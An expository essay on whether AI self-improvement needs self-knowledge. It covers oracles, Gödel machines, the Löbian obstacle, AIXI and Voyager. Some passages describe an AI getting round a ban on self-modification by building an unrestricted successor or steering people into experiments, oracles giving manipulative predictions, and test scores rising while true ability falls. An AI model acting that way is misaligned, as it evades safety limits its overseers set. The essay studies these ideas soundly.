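Byrnes gave three examples of predictors that might qualify: a future descendant of GPT-2 (OpenAI's language model at the time), an algorithm loosely based on the human neocortex, and an imaginary computer of unlimited power running Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so a program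 ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Byrnes thought that a computer applying this method to the whole internet would never conclude that it was a computer running Solomonoff induction.

A commenter replied that this example, Solomonoff induction, is a special case. It considers only ordinary programs as hypotheses, and no ordinary program can carry it out, so it can't include itself among them. This limit doesn't apply to the other two examples, and the commenter expected both to form self-models, partly because the brain-like one sounds like a description of human beings.

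Byrnes then wrote, as a correction, that the imaginary computer selects a predictive algorithm, and the question is whether *that algorithm* has a concept of itself. The algorithm can refer to the system even if the rule that selects it does not. This applies well beyond Solomonoff induction, including to training neural networks.

Training might favour a network that represents itself because, as the commenter pointed out, it is often easier to predict the world if you know that you affect it. Suppose an oracle publishes a yearly forecast of the percentage of laboratories that will adopt a new chip. Without a forecast, 20% would adopt it, and a published forecast of p raises the actual figure to 20 + 0.6p. An oracle that forecasts the previous year's result will publish 20%, then 32%, then about 39%, and approach 50%, the only forecast that comes true. It needs no concept of itself to do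 this, because the results it learns from already include the effect of its forecasts. An oracle that understood this effect and recognised the forecast as its own could publish 50% immediately. A self-model without self-location would help less, since the oracle could predict what "the oracle in Mexico" was about to publish without recognising that its own answer would be that forecast. In this example, self-location makes learning faster but isn't necessary.

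The commenter's main objection was that nobody knows how to build a powerful predictor without a self-concept, or how to tell in advance whether a design will have one. Later experiments strengthen this objection, because they found signs that trained language models acquire some knowledge of themselves. Byrnes suggested labelling some of a program's variables as knowledge of the world and others as knowledge of the system, then verifying that the two never mix. He admitted that he did not know how to program this separation or whether a strong predictor could have it.

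Another commenter proposed removing information about the system from its data, but doubted that anyone could do it thoroughly. He had worked at an advertising company that anonymised customer records to meet the European legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow each record down to three people on average. Byrnes answered that a system needs both a record of what it did internally and evidence of what happened as a result to learn how its choices affect the world. He would block access to the internal record and accept that the system will see evidence of the results.

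Information about the oracle would certainly reach the system if the loop repeated, because newspapers would be full of stories about the oracle in Mexico after the cancer cure. If someone then asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the system might answer that scientists in Mexico will get one from their oracle. It would then have to predict its own answer, and it couldn't do so by simulating itself exactly, because the simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end. Byrnes's remedy is to ask for a cure discovered by a group with no access to AI oracles. His follow-up post, *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (August 2019), warned that a predictor that learns from its interactions might start giving manipulative answers instead of pure predictions.

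### What the people outside contribute

Byrnes concedes that keeping a person in the loop makes improvement slower, though probably fast enough. But the people in his loop know that the type of machine the oracle describes is the one in front of them, choose which suggestions to try, and test whether the new version predicts better. A defender of self-models could therefore say that the oracle is only part of the self-improving system, which also includes people who know what they are improving.

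One way to test this reply is to replace the people with a script. The script copies the oracle's code from a fixed file location, makes the change described in the oracle's answer, trains the new version, and keeps whichever version does better on data neither has seen. The file location takes the place of the knowledge "this is me". Given the location of a rival's code instead, the script would improve the rival in the same way. An address is enough to direct improvements to the right machine, so this part of the people's work does not require self-location.

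Their judgement is harder to replace. If each trial takes a month of training, the script can test only 12 suggestions a year, so it matters a great deal which ones it tests. Someone also has to decide what the comparison should measure. These are problems of search and verification, and a concept of "me" would not solve either. But they do show that the system that keeps improving includes more than the oracle, since the people, or whatever replaces them, initiate the improvements.

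### Simulated researchers

Even if the oracle still has no concept of itself, its suggestions may not be good enough. A system that predicts human text predicts what human scientists would probably propose, including their mistakes. *Simulators* (2022), a widely read account of language models by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model to the laws of physics. The laws govern everything that happens without aiming at any outcome, and the model can likewise produce many different characters without being any of them. janus adds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's power. A prompt that begins like a mediocre paper will therefore tend to get a mediocre continuation.

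The obvious remedy is to ask for a brilliant paper. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined this approach in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), where "conditioning" means specifying some circumstances and having the model predict what would follow. They warn that if the requested work is far beyond human ability, the model may infer that an AI system wrote it. Suppose the model expects AI systems to write one in 1,000 future papers. It gives a human paper a one-in-a-million chance of containing a major breakthrough, and an AI paper a chance of one in 100. Given that a paper contains a breakthrough, the odds that an AI wrote it are then

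(1/1,000 × 1/100) : (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 10 : 1.

The model would therefore write what it expects an AI to write. This removes the human limit, but the answer then depends on the model's guesses about AI systems, possibly including itself. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the imagined AI might have harmful aims. Byrnes's instruction to imagine a group without AI oracles would avoid the problem but bring back the human limit.

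Even if each step is limited to what a human researcher could do, the total progress need not be, because researchers build on earlier results. Operators could simulate 1,000 researchers for ten simulated years, with each one reading the others' papers. If the papers are only placed in the model's prompt, any benefit disappears when the session ends. But if the operators train the model on the papers, or use them to design its successor, the outputs influence later learning, which would be self-improvement if performance rises.

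Whether the system improves depends on whether the simulated papers are right. When a simulated researcher reports that a new design lowered the error by 3%, the model has only predicted what such a paper would contain, and nobody has trained the design. If each step in a line of research has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that 50 steps are all sound is only 8%. But if someone really runs each experiment and the model retries any step that fails, 50 sound steps take about 53 attempts on average. Accumulated simulations could thus amount to self-improvement if their claims are reliably tested along the way. Without such tests, they are more likely to produce a long line of research that is plausible but wrong.

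The theorem that Huang and colleagues start from rules out new information in a loop with no outside input, but it allows a model to work out the consequences of what it already contains. These can be extensive, as they are in mathematics. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, models trained on their own solutions progressed from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers, with no apparent levelling off. But the rule for addition is the same at every length. Nobody knows whether the existing machine learning literature similarly implies a much better learning algorithm, or whether finding one requires new experiments.

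A simulated researcher might also write "I often get signs wrong" and recheck an equation. That weakness belongs to a human character, and the model itself may rarely get signs wrong but constantly miscount items in a list. Rechecking could still help, since it helps almost anyone. If training then rewarded the checks that caught real errors, the checks would come to match the model's own weaknesses, and the self-monitoring it copied from humans would gradually become something closer to a self-model.

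Byrnes later doubted that prediction alone produces invention. In 2019 he thought designers could discard most or all reinforcement learning and hand-code which parts of the world deserve the most attention. By the time of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he expected a powerful system to need reinforcement learning to discover which thoughts are worth pursuing. A mathematician looking for a proof pursues the ideas that seem promising and drops the rest, and on this view a system has to learn such preferences from success and failure. His later view undermines the premise that a pure predictor can describe substantial improvements, but the requirement it adds is goal-directed thinking, not self-knowledge.

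### Evolution as a test case

One of Byrnes's commenters cited biological evolution as an optimising process with no awareness of itself. The commenter was arguing that such a process can still behave dangerously, but the example also bears on whether improvement needs a self-model. Evolution produces organisms, and the survivors are the material for the next round. Byrnes explained that a helpful mutation arises by chance, without foresight, then becomes common because its carriers leave more descendants. DNA stores the results of past trials and is a kind of blueprint for building the next organism, but evolution never uses it to predict what evolution will do.

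The commenter also claimed that evolution has become better at evolving. Biologists call a population's capacity to produce useful variation its evolvability, and experiments provide evidence that this capacity can evolve. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* descended from one ancestor. The researchers freeze samples along the way so they can later thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. This lets them measure improvement without influencing the bacteria's evolution.

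In 2011, Robert Woods and colleagues studied bacteria from one of these populations, frozen after about 500 generations. At that point, the lineages that later took over were less fit than those that later died out. When the researchers restarted evolution from both groups many times, the eventual winners tended to adapt further, and they had won because they had more room to improve. In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues reported that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, more and more slowly but along a curve with no upper limit.

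Evolution therefore shows that a process can improve, and improve its ability to improve, without a model of itself. It doesn't prove that such improvement can continue forever, since life on Earth has evolved for a finite time, a few billion years.

Evolution does not necessarily improve organisms in ways an engineer would choose. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in the current environment. Cave fish have lost their eyes and many parasites have lost genes that their ancestors needed, and these changes count as successes by that standard. A similar process would produce steady progress in reasoning or machine design only if someone supplied a test that rewarded it.

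Evolution is also extremely slow, partly because some improvements need several mutations at once. Suppose an improvement needs two particular mutations, each of which occurs once in a billion copies. If each helps on its own, selection can preserve the first until the second appears, so a few billion copies may be enough. If neither helps without the other and they have to arise together, it takes about a billion billion copies. A designer with a model of the organism could make both changes at once without a model of itself, so the calculation is an argument for foresight and third-person knowledge.

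Evolution's slowness is also an imperfect guide to the speed of input-output fitting. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, while training moves the parameters in a direction that should lower the loss. Training is therefore far better directed than evolution, even though it has no more self-knowledge.

Human culture improved our tools much faster than evolution improved our brains, but we can't tell whether our self-models explain the speed. People also have language, foresight and written records, and there is no comparison group that had everything except a self-model. LessWrong's reference page *Recursive Self-Improvement* doesn't count human progress as recursive, because our brains have stayed the same for some 50,000 years. It predicts that without modifying them we would eventually get stuck, when a new discovery required more knowledge than anyone could acquire in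 a lifetime. Human progress is still recursive in the broader sense, even though the brain stays fixed.

### Improving without touching one's own code

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised a proposal to make AI safer by forbidding it from modifying itself. In *Self-Improvement Without Self-Modification* (2015), he argued that this may restrict an AI less than it seems. The AI could build a second agent without the restriction and hand over its resources. Or it could stay in charge and alter the process around it. For example, an AI that may not experiment on people could give advice that leads to more natural experiments, which would give it better data to learn from without changing its code. In a 2019 report for the same institute, Eric Drexler likewise held that new capabilities do not require self-modification.

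The forum post *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* describes another case, in which two AIs each use the other for some task and adjust the other's code to make it more useful. Neither can modify itself or wants to. The post compares them to two functions, f and g, that are recursive because they call each other, although neither calls itself. Similarly, the two AIs could keep improving without either one changing itself.

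A commenter on that post described another route, in which the AI runs a better program without modifying itself. A person with enough paper can work through any computer program by hand, though very slowly. The commenter called the slowdown an "emulation penalty", the time a program takes when the AI emulates it divided by the time it takes when run directly on the machine. An AI that can write and run low-level machine instructions has a penalty of 1. The commenter guessed at 10 to 100 for an AI restricted to a higher-level programming language, and billions or more for one that has to use paper. A system banned from modifying itself may therefore still be able to run any program, though some would be too slow to be useful.

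These routes make it less clear what "self" means. Yampolskiy (2015) asks what the word refers to if a system replaces most of its code in each generation, and notes that a system could make a different, better system instead of changing itself. Armstrong's examples don't show that a self-model is unnecessary. His AI works around its own limitations, and it would do this better if it knew what they were. The pair of AIs is a stronger case, because each needs to understand only the other. If a second oracle did the work of the people in Byrnes's proposal, each oracle could study the other as a separate system, and both could improve without either knowing that it was part of the loop.

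## Gödel machines: self-improvement by proofs about one's own code

A Gödel machine is a design for a program that contains a full description of itself and rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial. Two AIs that adjust each other's code, by contrast, can both improve without either one studying itself. Schmidhuber named the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, call it the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, so our knowledge of it comes from theorems.

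### The parts of the machine

The machine is an ordinary computer that runs in discrete time steps. Its memory holds a program, p, with two parts. One part, e, interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs that some change to p would be an improvement. The machine can overwrite both parts.

A proof needs axioms to start from. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, the designers supply axioms that describe:

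- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next
- the initial contents of the memory, including p itself
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it responds to the machine's outputs
- the rewards, the costs (including the cost of computing) and the utility function u, which defines the goal

A typical utility function is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

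u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step.

The searcher tries short programs called proof techniques, which write proofs line by line. A technique can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory currently contains. Reading memory can change its contents. For example, the pointer that tracks the current instruction moves while the machine is reading it. A fixed protocol blocks such readings, though the machine can sometimes deduce the value from its code.

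A technique also writes a candidate program, *switchprog*, into a reserved part of the memory. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which has the form

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(keep running p at time t₁).

A short routine then checks that t₁ has not passed, sets a bit from 0 to 1, and hands control to *switchprog*. The new program may rewrite all the machine's software, including the searcher and the axioms. It may also change the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the change is better under the old one.

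### One small rewrite

Schmidhuber suggests a simple environment in which the machine earns rewards by pressing a lever. Suppose the machine will run for 1,000 steps and earns one point for each step it spends pressing. Its initial program begins with a long set-up phase and won't touch the lever until step 501. The searcher finds a *switchprog* that does nothing except press the lever, and installing it takes five steps. For t₁ = 100, the proof could go as follows:

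1. If the machine switches at step 100, it presses the lever from step 106 to step 1,000 and earns 895 points.
2. If it never switches, it starts pressing at step 501 and earns 500 points.
3. If it switches later, it can do so at step 101 at the earliest. No program could then start pressing before step 107, so it earns at most 894 points.
4. Since 895 is more than either alternative, the target theorem is true.

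The second line depends on the axioms about the machine's own code, because they establish that the set-up phase lasts until step 500. Without a description of its own code, the machine couldn't work out what it would earn by staying the same.

The axioms describe the machine in the third person. An engineer with the same axioms could write the same proof about a machine in another room. The rewrite affects the right machine because *switchprog* overwrites the memory of the computer that runs it. If the designers had loaded the axioms for a different machine, the proof could be valid and the rewrite still harmful. The machine comes closest to locating itself when it reads its clock, which it has to do because the proof is useless if step 100 has already passed.

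After this rewrite, the machine no longer has a proof searcher or a description of itself, so it can't improve again. Schmidhuber accepts this, noting that in certain uninteresting environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb."

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes a formally specified utility function and consistent axioms. Under these assumptions, every rewrite that follows from a target theorem is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting the new program now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another.

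The target theorem compares making a rewrite now with continuing as before, which includes any better rewrites the machine would find later. If waiting for one of those were worthwhile, the theorem would be false, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement that would prevent a bigger one. Schmidhuber argues that the machine also doesn't need separate levels for improving its improver, because the proof that justifies a rewrite already accounts for its effects on all later rewrites.

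The axioms must be true of the actual machine and its surroundings, as well as consistent. If someone has disconnected the lever, for example, the machine will still prove that it should press the lever, and will earn nothing. "Globally optimal" is also narrower than it sounds, because the theorem compares the new program only with the alternatives that the present searcher would go on to find.

The theorem guarantees the quality of any rewrite the machine makes, but not that it will make one. It holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and keeps its first program forever, so it does not prove that improvement will be open-ended.

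Finding proofs can also take a lot of computation. The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques in proportion to the probability it assigns each one, so a technique with probability P that takes f steps to run takes roughly f/P steps to find. If the technique is 20 instructions long, with ten equally likely instructions at each position, P is 10⁻²⁰. If it also takes 1,000 steps to run, finding it takes about 10²³ steps, or some three million years at a billion steps per second. The search still has an optimal order of complexity, because the factor 1/P doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine might find a rewrite that makes its searcher much faster, but it would have to find that rewrite with the original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems designers should add to the axioms to give a practical version a head start.

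### The Löbian obstacle

The lever-pressing program makes no further decisions, so it was easy to prove what it would do. For improvement to continue, the new program must keep a proof searcher, and the old machine must prove something about decisions that will rest on proofs not yet found. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying "tiling" agents, which create successors that share their important properties, like a tile repeated across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trust, in this setting, comes from a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true.

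The obstacle comes from two theorems about any formal system T that is strong enough for arithmetic. Gödel proved that if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a sharper result: if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P itself. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves that if P is provable in T, then P is true.
2. Make a new system by adding the axiom "P is false" to T. The new system can then prove that P is not provable in T.
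3. If T can't prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The new system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the new system must be inconsistent.
5. Adding "P is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

T can thus prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this blocks rewrites. Their agent has a safe default action and departs from it only if it has a proof in T that another action is at least as good. Suppose it considers replacing itself with a successor that works the same way and also uses T. By inspecting the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take its default action or take one that T proves to be at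 least as good. To approve the rewrite, the agent must also prove that the chosen action is at least as good. This requires the principle "if T proves it, it's true" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can already prove are good enough.

The agent would therefore have to evaluate all the successor's possible choices in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a successor that can make new discoveries. A human engineer who believes that T is reliable can take the missing step. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a rewrite can't even affirm that its own reasoning before the rewrite is sound, so the problem doesn't come from the successor being unfamiliar.

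Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem, which affects both sides of the target theorem. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps using T, which can't prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the machine can't prove that waiting won't lead it to adopt the best possible program by accident. It therefore can't prove that switching is strictly better.

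This argument doesn't apply to the lever example because no program could earn more than 894 points after waiting. Few realistic tasks have such a limit. Schmidhuber's other example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the searcher. He thinks this rewrite may be easy to justify, but he doesn't give a proof. One might show that the faster searcher would find everything the slower one would, only sooner.

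Removing the obstacle by adding an axiom that T is reliable would make T inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to show what can go wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. If it waits, its unchanged program will face the same choice at the next step, and will then either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. If the agent trusts such proofs, it can conclude that waiting is fine. It reaches the same conclusion at every step, so it never presses the button. An agent without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button immediately.

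### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy is a series of systems in which T₁ is T₀ plus an axiom that T₀ is reliable, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another in this way. A more promising result, also by Fallenstein, is an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves the next reliable for a limited class of statements. The class includes claims that a checkable condition, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", holds at every future time t. This allows an unlimited series of rewrites, but Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

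Real machines can use only proofs of limited length, which weakens the obstacle. For any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P in at most k symbols, then P is true." If such a proof exists, T proves P, and if none exists, T can establish this by checking every text of up to k symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, however, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols, so a machine would need a far shorter argument. The exact length required for such reasoning is still unsettled. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem: given a k-symbol proof that P follows from its own provability, how long might the shortest proof of P have to be?

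The machine could also accept high probability instead of proof. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. Over time it assigns high probability to the claim that a consistent system like T has no contradictions up to very large proof lengths. It also learns to rely on its own later probabilities, which come from more computation. It does both without having to prove that its reasoning is sound. But an agent that trusts its later beliefs will not necessarily choose to build good successors.

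Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up that second question in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

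More self-knowledge doesn't help an agent overcome the Löbian obstacle. The agent already has its complete source code and its successor's, but studying the code more closely won't give it the missing proof that the system it reasons with is reliable.

### Self-reference without self-awareness

A program doesn't need any special insight to obtain its own description. Consider this instruction:

Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

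Someone who follows the first sentence will write out the whole text, including that sentence. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code.

In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, known as the recursion theorem. Write φ_e for what program number e computes, and let f be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. Then there is some program e for which

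φ_e = φ_f(e).

For example, let f turn any program e into one that counts the characters in e's code. The theorem guarantees a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version, so it counts the characters in its own code. The same construction works for anything else a program can do with code.

Schmidhuber relies on the same fact when he explains how p can contain a description of p. Yet he also calls the Gödel machine "conscious" or "self-aware", in the sense that it can inspect and modify all of its own behaviour. He says this total self-reference makes the machine optimal.

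The machine has more than a copy of its code. Its axioms and searcher together work as a self-model, because they let it predict its own behaviour, as when it proves that it won't press the lever before step 501. It also uses this prediction to control what it does, which gives it a little awareness in the access sense. But it does all this by logical deduction from a description of itself, and a program that counts its own characters can get such a description by the same trick. The optimality theorem does not depend on felt experience.

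The recursion theorem also implies that no automatic judge can accept all improvements and nothing else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a gate, meaning a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. By the recursion theorem, someone can write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is no better than the current program or rejects one that is an improvement.

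A Gödel machine with reliable axioms avoids the first error by accepting only updates it can prove are better. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could work through all possible proofs and list every update the gate would accept. But no program can list every true improvement, because that can require establishing that the old program will run forever without giving an answer. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his machine must ignore unprovable improvements, but says people can't do much about them either.

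### AIXI and its fixed searcher

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced around 2000, tries to maximise reward without any model of itself. It extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It uses a weighted set of computable hypotheses to find the plan with the highest expected reward up to some time limit, then takes the first action of that plan.

Suppose AIXI can press either of two levers and has only two hypotheses. Either the left lever gives one point per press (weight 2/3), or the right one does (weight 1/3). AIXI presses the left lever and gets nothing, which rules out the first hypothesis, so it presses the right lever from then on. Its own action produced the evidence that improved its performance, though neither hypothesis is about AIXI. But with the full set of hypotheses, AIXI generally needs unlimited computing power.

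Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program must propose an action and estimate the reward it will earn. During a set-up phase, a proof searcher goes through all proofs up to length L and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. Before every action, AIXItl runs all the remaining programs, which could number about 10³⁰ if l is 100, and follows the one with the highest estimate.

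AIXItl uses proofs to find better programs but proves nothing about its own searcher. The candidate programs output ratings of themselves, but the searcher checks these ratings as it would any other output.

Schmidhuber replies that AIXItl can't improve its own searcher. Its set-up time grows in proportion to L × 2^L, and it can never find a shortcut. He says that fixed searchers like this are typically slowed by factors far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could start with AIXItl as its program for dealing with the environment and replace it as soon as it proved that another program was better.

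This is a good argument against leaving the searcher fixed, provided the machine can find the necessary proofs. But it doesn't show that the searcher must examine itself, since two machines could each improve the other's searcher. Either way, proving that a searcher should change requires a description of that searcher.

AIXI also can't include itself in its model of the environment, and more speed would not solve this problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) criticise traditional models that treat an agent as separate from its environment and acting on it from outside. AIXI is such an agent. Like Solomonoff induction, it is not computable, so it can't appear in its own hypotheses. AIXItl is computable, but it takes far longer than t steps per decision, so it can't be one of the programs it considers.

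Suppose the right lever also cuts the power to the computer running the agent. AIXI could consider that rewards might stop after it presses the lever. But it has no hypothesis in which the press stops the computation that chooses its actions, and it couldn't learn from the accident afterward. Fallenstein and Soares note that AIXI also assumes its future versions will keep choosing the actions with the highest expected utility. An agent that can rewrite itself can't take this for granted.

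Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed a formal measure of intelligence for agents that are part of an environment that computes and can modify them. Such an agent can't have a complete model of the world because, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains, the model would have to include every detail of the agent and would therefore be as big as the agent. The Gödel machine has its full code but faces the same limit, because it can't store a complete copy of its working memory inside that memory. It relies instead on proofs about selected facts, such as when the set-up phase ends.

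### Proofs and tests

Proof-based improvement needs a third-person description of the machine, because a proof about a program has to start from facts about that program. Improvement by experiment may not need one, since someone can run two versions of a program, compare their scores and keep the better one without knowing how either works. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with tests of this kind, as do the self-editing coding systems that Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. But Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes it worth revisiting systems whose self-modifications must come with proofs.

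Tests are easier to carry out than proofs, but they guarantee less. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that runs a limited number of candidates for a limited time can reliably pick one with a higher *measured* score whenever one exists, but that the true score can fall meanwhile. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each rewrite makes the program fast enough on one task for it to count, and breaks its solution to another that was still too slow. After five rewrites, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can really solve has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

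## The argument that lasting improvement needs self-knowledge

Improvement by testing still depends on decisions about which changes to try, which tasks to test them on and what counts as better. In AlphaZero, STaR and Absolute Zero, the designers made most of these decisions in advance. Several theorists argue that systems like these will eventually reach a limit, and that a system needs some knowledge of itself to keep improving.

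### The case for metacognition

*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, a position paper by Liu and van der Schaar (2025), states this view most directly. They borrow the idea of metacognition from developmental psychology and divide it into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge covers what one can already do, what a task demands and which ways of learning work best. Planning means deciding what to learn next and how. Evaluation means checking how the learning went and adjusting later plans.

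In their example, an athlete taking up a new sport knows that she has endurance but lacks agility. She plans drills that progress from simple to complex, tracks how many of her passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practicing alone stops helping.

In most self-improving AI systems, the designers do these jobs. They choose the tasks, the training method and the measure of success, and the system follows the resulting procedure. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition. Their argument against relying on it goes roughly as follows:

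1. A system that keeps improving will meet new kinds of tasks, and its abilities will change.
2. A fixed learning procedure can fail in either situation.
3. Something must then notice the failure and revise the procedure.
4. People can do this, but they are too slow and expensive to do it indefinitely.
5. The system must therefore do it itself.

They illustrate the second premise with STaR-style training, which works for reasoning problems with known answers but may not help a robot learn fine motor skills. Their example of a system outgrowing its procedure is a model whose answers improve faster than its ability to check them, which shrinks the generation-verification gap.

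The second premise is plausible for whole training loops, even if a general enough rule for updating the weights can stay the same. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, works for text, images and games. But the feedback it relies on differs between domains, and so far people have had to supply it.

Liu and van der Schaar support their position with three case studies. STaR has almost no intrinsic metacognition. Voyager, a system that plays Minecraft, chooses its own tasks and tracks its progress. In Generative Agents, a language model runs the characters in a simulated town, who periodically reflect on their memories and change their plans. Liu and van der Schaar conclude that systems with more intrinsic metacognition seem to make more sustained progress, especially in the variety and novelty of what they can do. But the three systems do such different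 things that comparing them can't isolate the effect of metacognition, and the simulated town was not designed to acquire problem-solving skills. Voyager is the best evidence, because its creators tested it with its parts removed one at a time.

### Voyager

Minecraft has no fixed goal, but players usually gather materials and make better tools, first from wood, then stone, iron and diamond. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds a player around GPT-4, OpenAI's best language model at the time. GPT-4's weights never change, and all the learning takes place in a growing library of short programs.

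Each cycle starts by prompting GPT-4 to propose a task. The prompt lists the player's possessions, surroundings and health, along with the tasks it has completed and failed. The designers also included instructions to discover as many diverse things as possible but not to choose anything too hard yet.

GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task, and Voyager runs it in the game. If the program fails, the next prompt includes any error messages and feedback from the game, such as a note that the player needs seven more iron ingots. A separate instance of GPT-4 judges whether the player has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

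When the critic approves a program, Voyager saves it in the library with a description. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs, and new programs can build on them. For instance, a program that fights zombies might help Voyager fight spiders.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the comparison systems. It was also the only system to make a diamond tool, though in only one of three runs. Without the library, it never made one, and its discoveries tended to level off. Removing the critic reduced the number of items by 73%, and choosing tasks at random reduced it by 93%.

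Liu and van der Schaar also emphasise that Voyager did better when it chose its own tasks than when it followed a curriculum designed by an expert. Wang and colleagues say that the manual curriculum required a lot of expertise and took no account of the player's current situation. The comparison is close to a test of intrinsic planning against extrinsic planning, but the two versions also differed in whether the choice of tasks depended on the player's situation. A fairer test would compare GPT-4 with a simple program that took the situation into account, for example by picking the next item for which the player had the ingredients. GPT-4 had also learned a great deal about Minecraft from the internet, so its choices may have been better because it knew the game well, even if it knew little about itself.

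Voyager uses a third-person description of itself. Ordinary code records what the player owns and which tasks it has completed, and GPT-4 could use the same kind of record to advise a different player. GPT-4 may estimate what the player can manage, which would be a simple self-model, but Voyager has no separate part for this. The designers also did some of the planning. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a study of a later version that can process images, the prompt for choosing tasks focuses on collecting resources "from wooden to diamond."

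Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that Voyager can change what it learns but not how it learns, and that their broader hypothesis still needs "rigorous, systematic studies." Voyager shows that choosing tasks to suit the learner's current abilities can help a great deal, but it doesn't show that the learner itself has to choose them.

### Who has to revise the procedure?

If a person programs an agent to reflect on its learning, the metacognition may not belong to the agent. Liu and van der Schaar say in a footnote that every agent gets its start from people, and that metacognition is intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning from then on. By this standard, Voyager's choice of tasks is its own, even though people wrote the instructions for choosing.

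Under this definition, the last step of their argument depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose the chess program from the earlier sections stops improving. A script then trains 20 copies with different learning settings, keeps the strongest after a week, and repeats the process. The script revises the learning procedure without human help, and the chess program does no planning or evaluation. If the script is not part of the system, neither the system nor a person revised the procedure, so the last step fails. If the script is part of the system, the system revised its own procedure, but by comparing scores, without a self-model.

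Liu and van der Schaar come close to this idea when they discuss how agents might acquire metacognition. One of their suggestions is evolutionary selection, in which many agents learn in parallel and those that improve themselves most effectively survive. A process outside the agents would then produce the metacognition.

Proponents of this argument could reply that the script is also a fixed procedure and will fail in turn. But as Schaul notes, something always stays fixed, so moving the reviser inside the agent only changes which part is fixed. Systems such as Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that generates their edits, reduce the fixed part without eliminating it.

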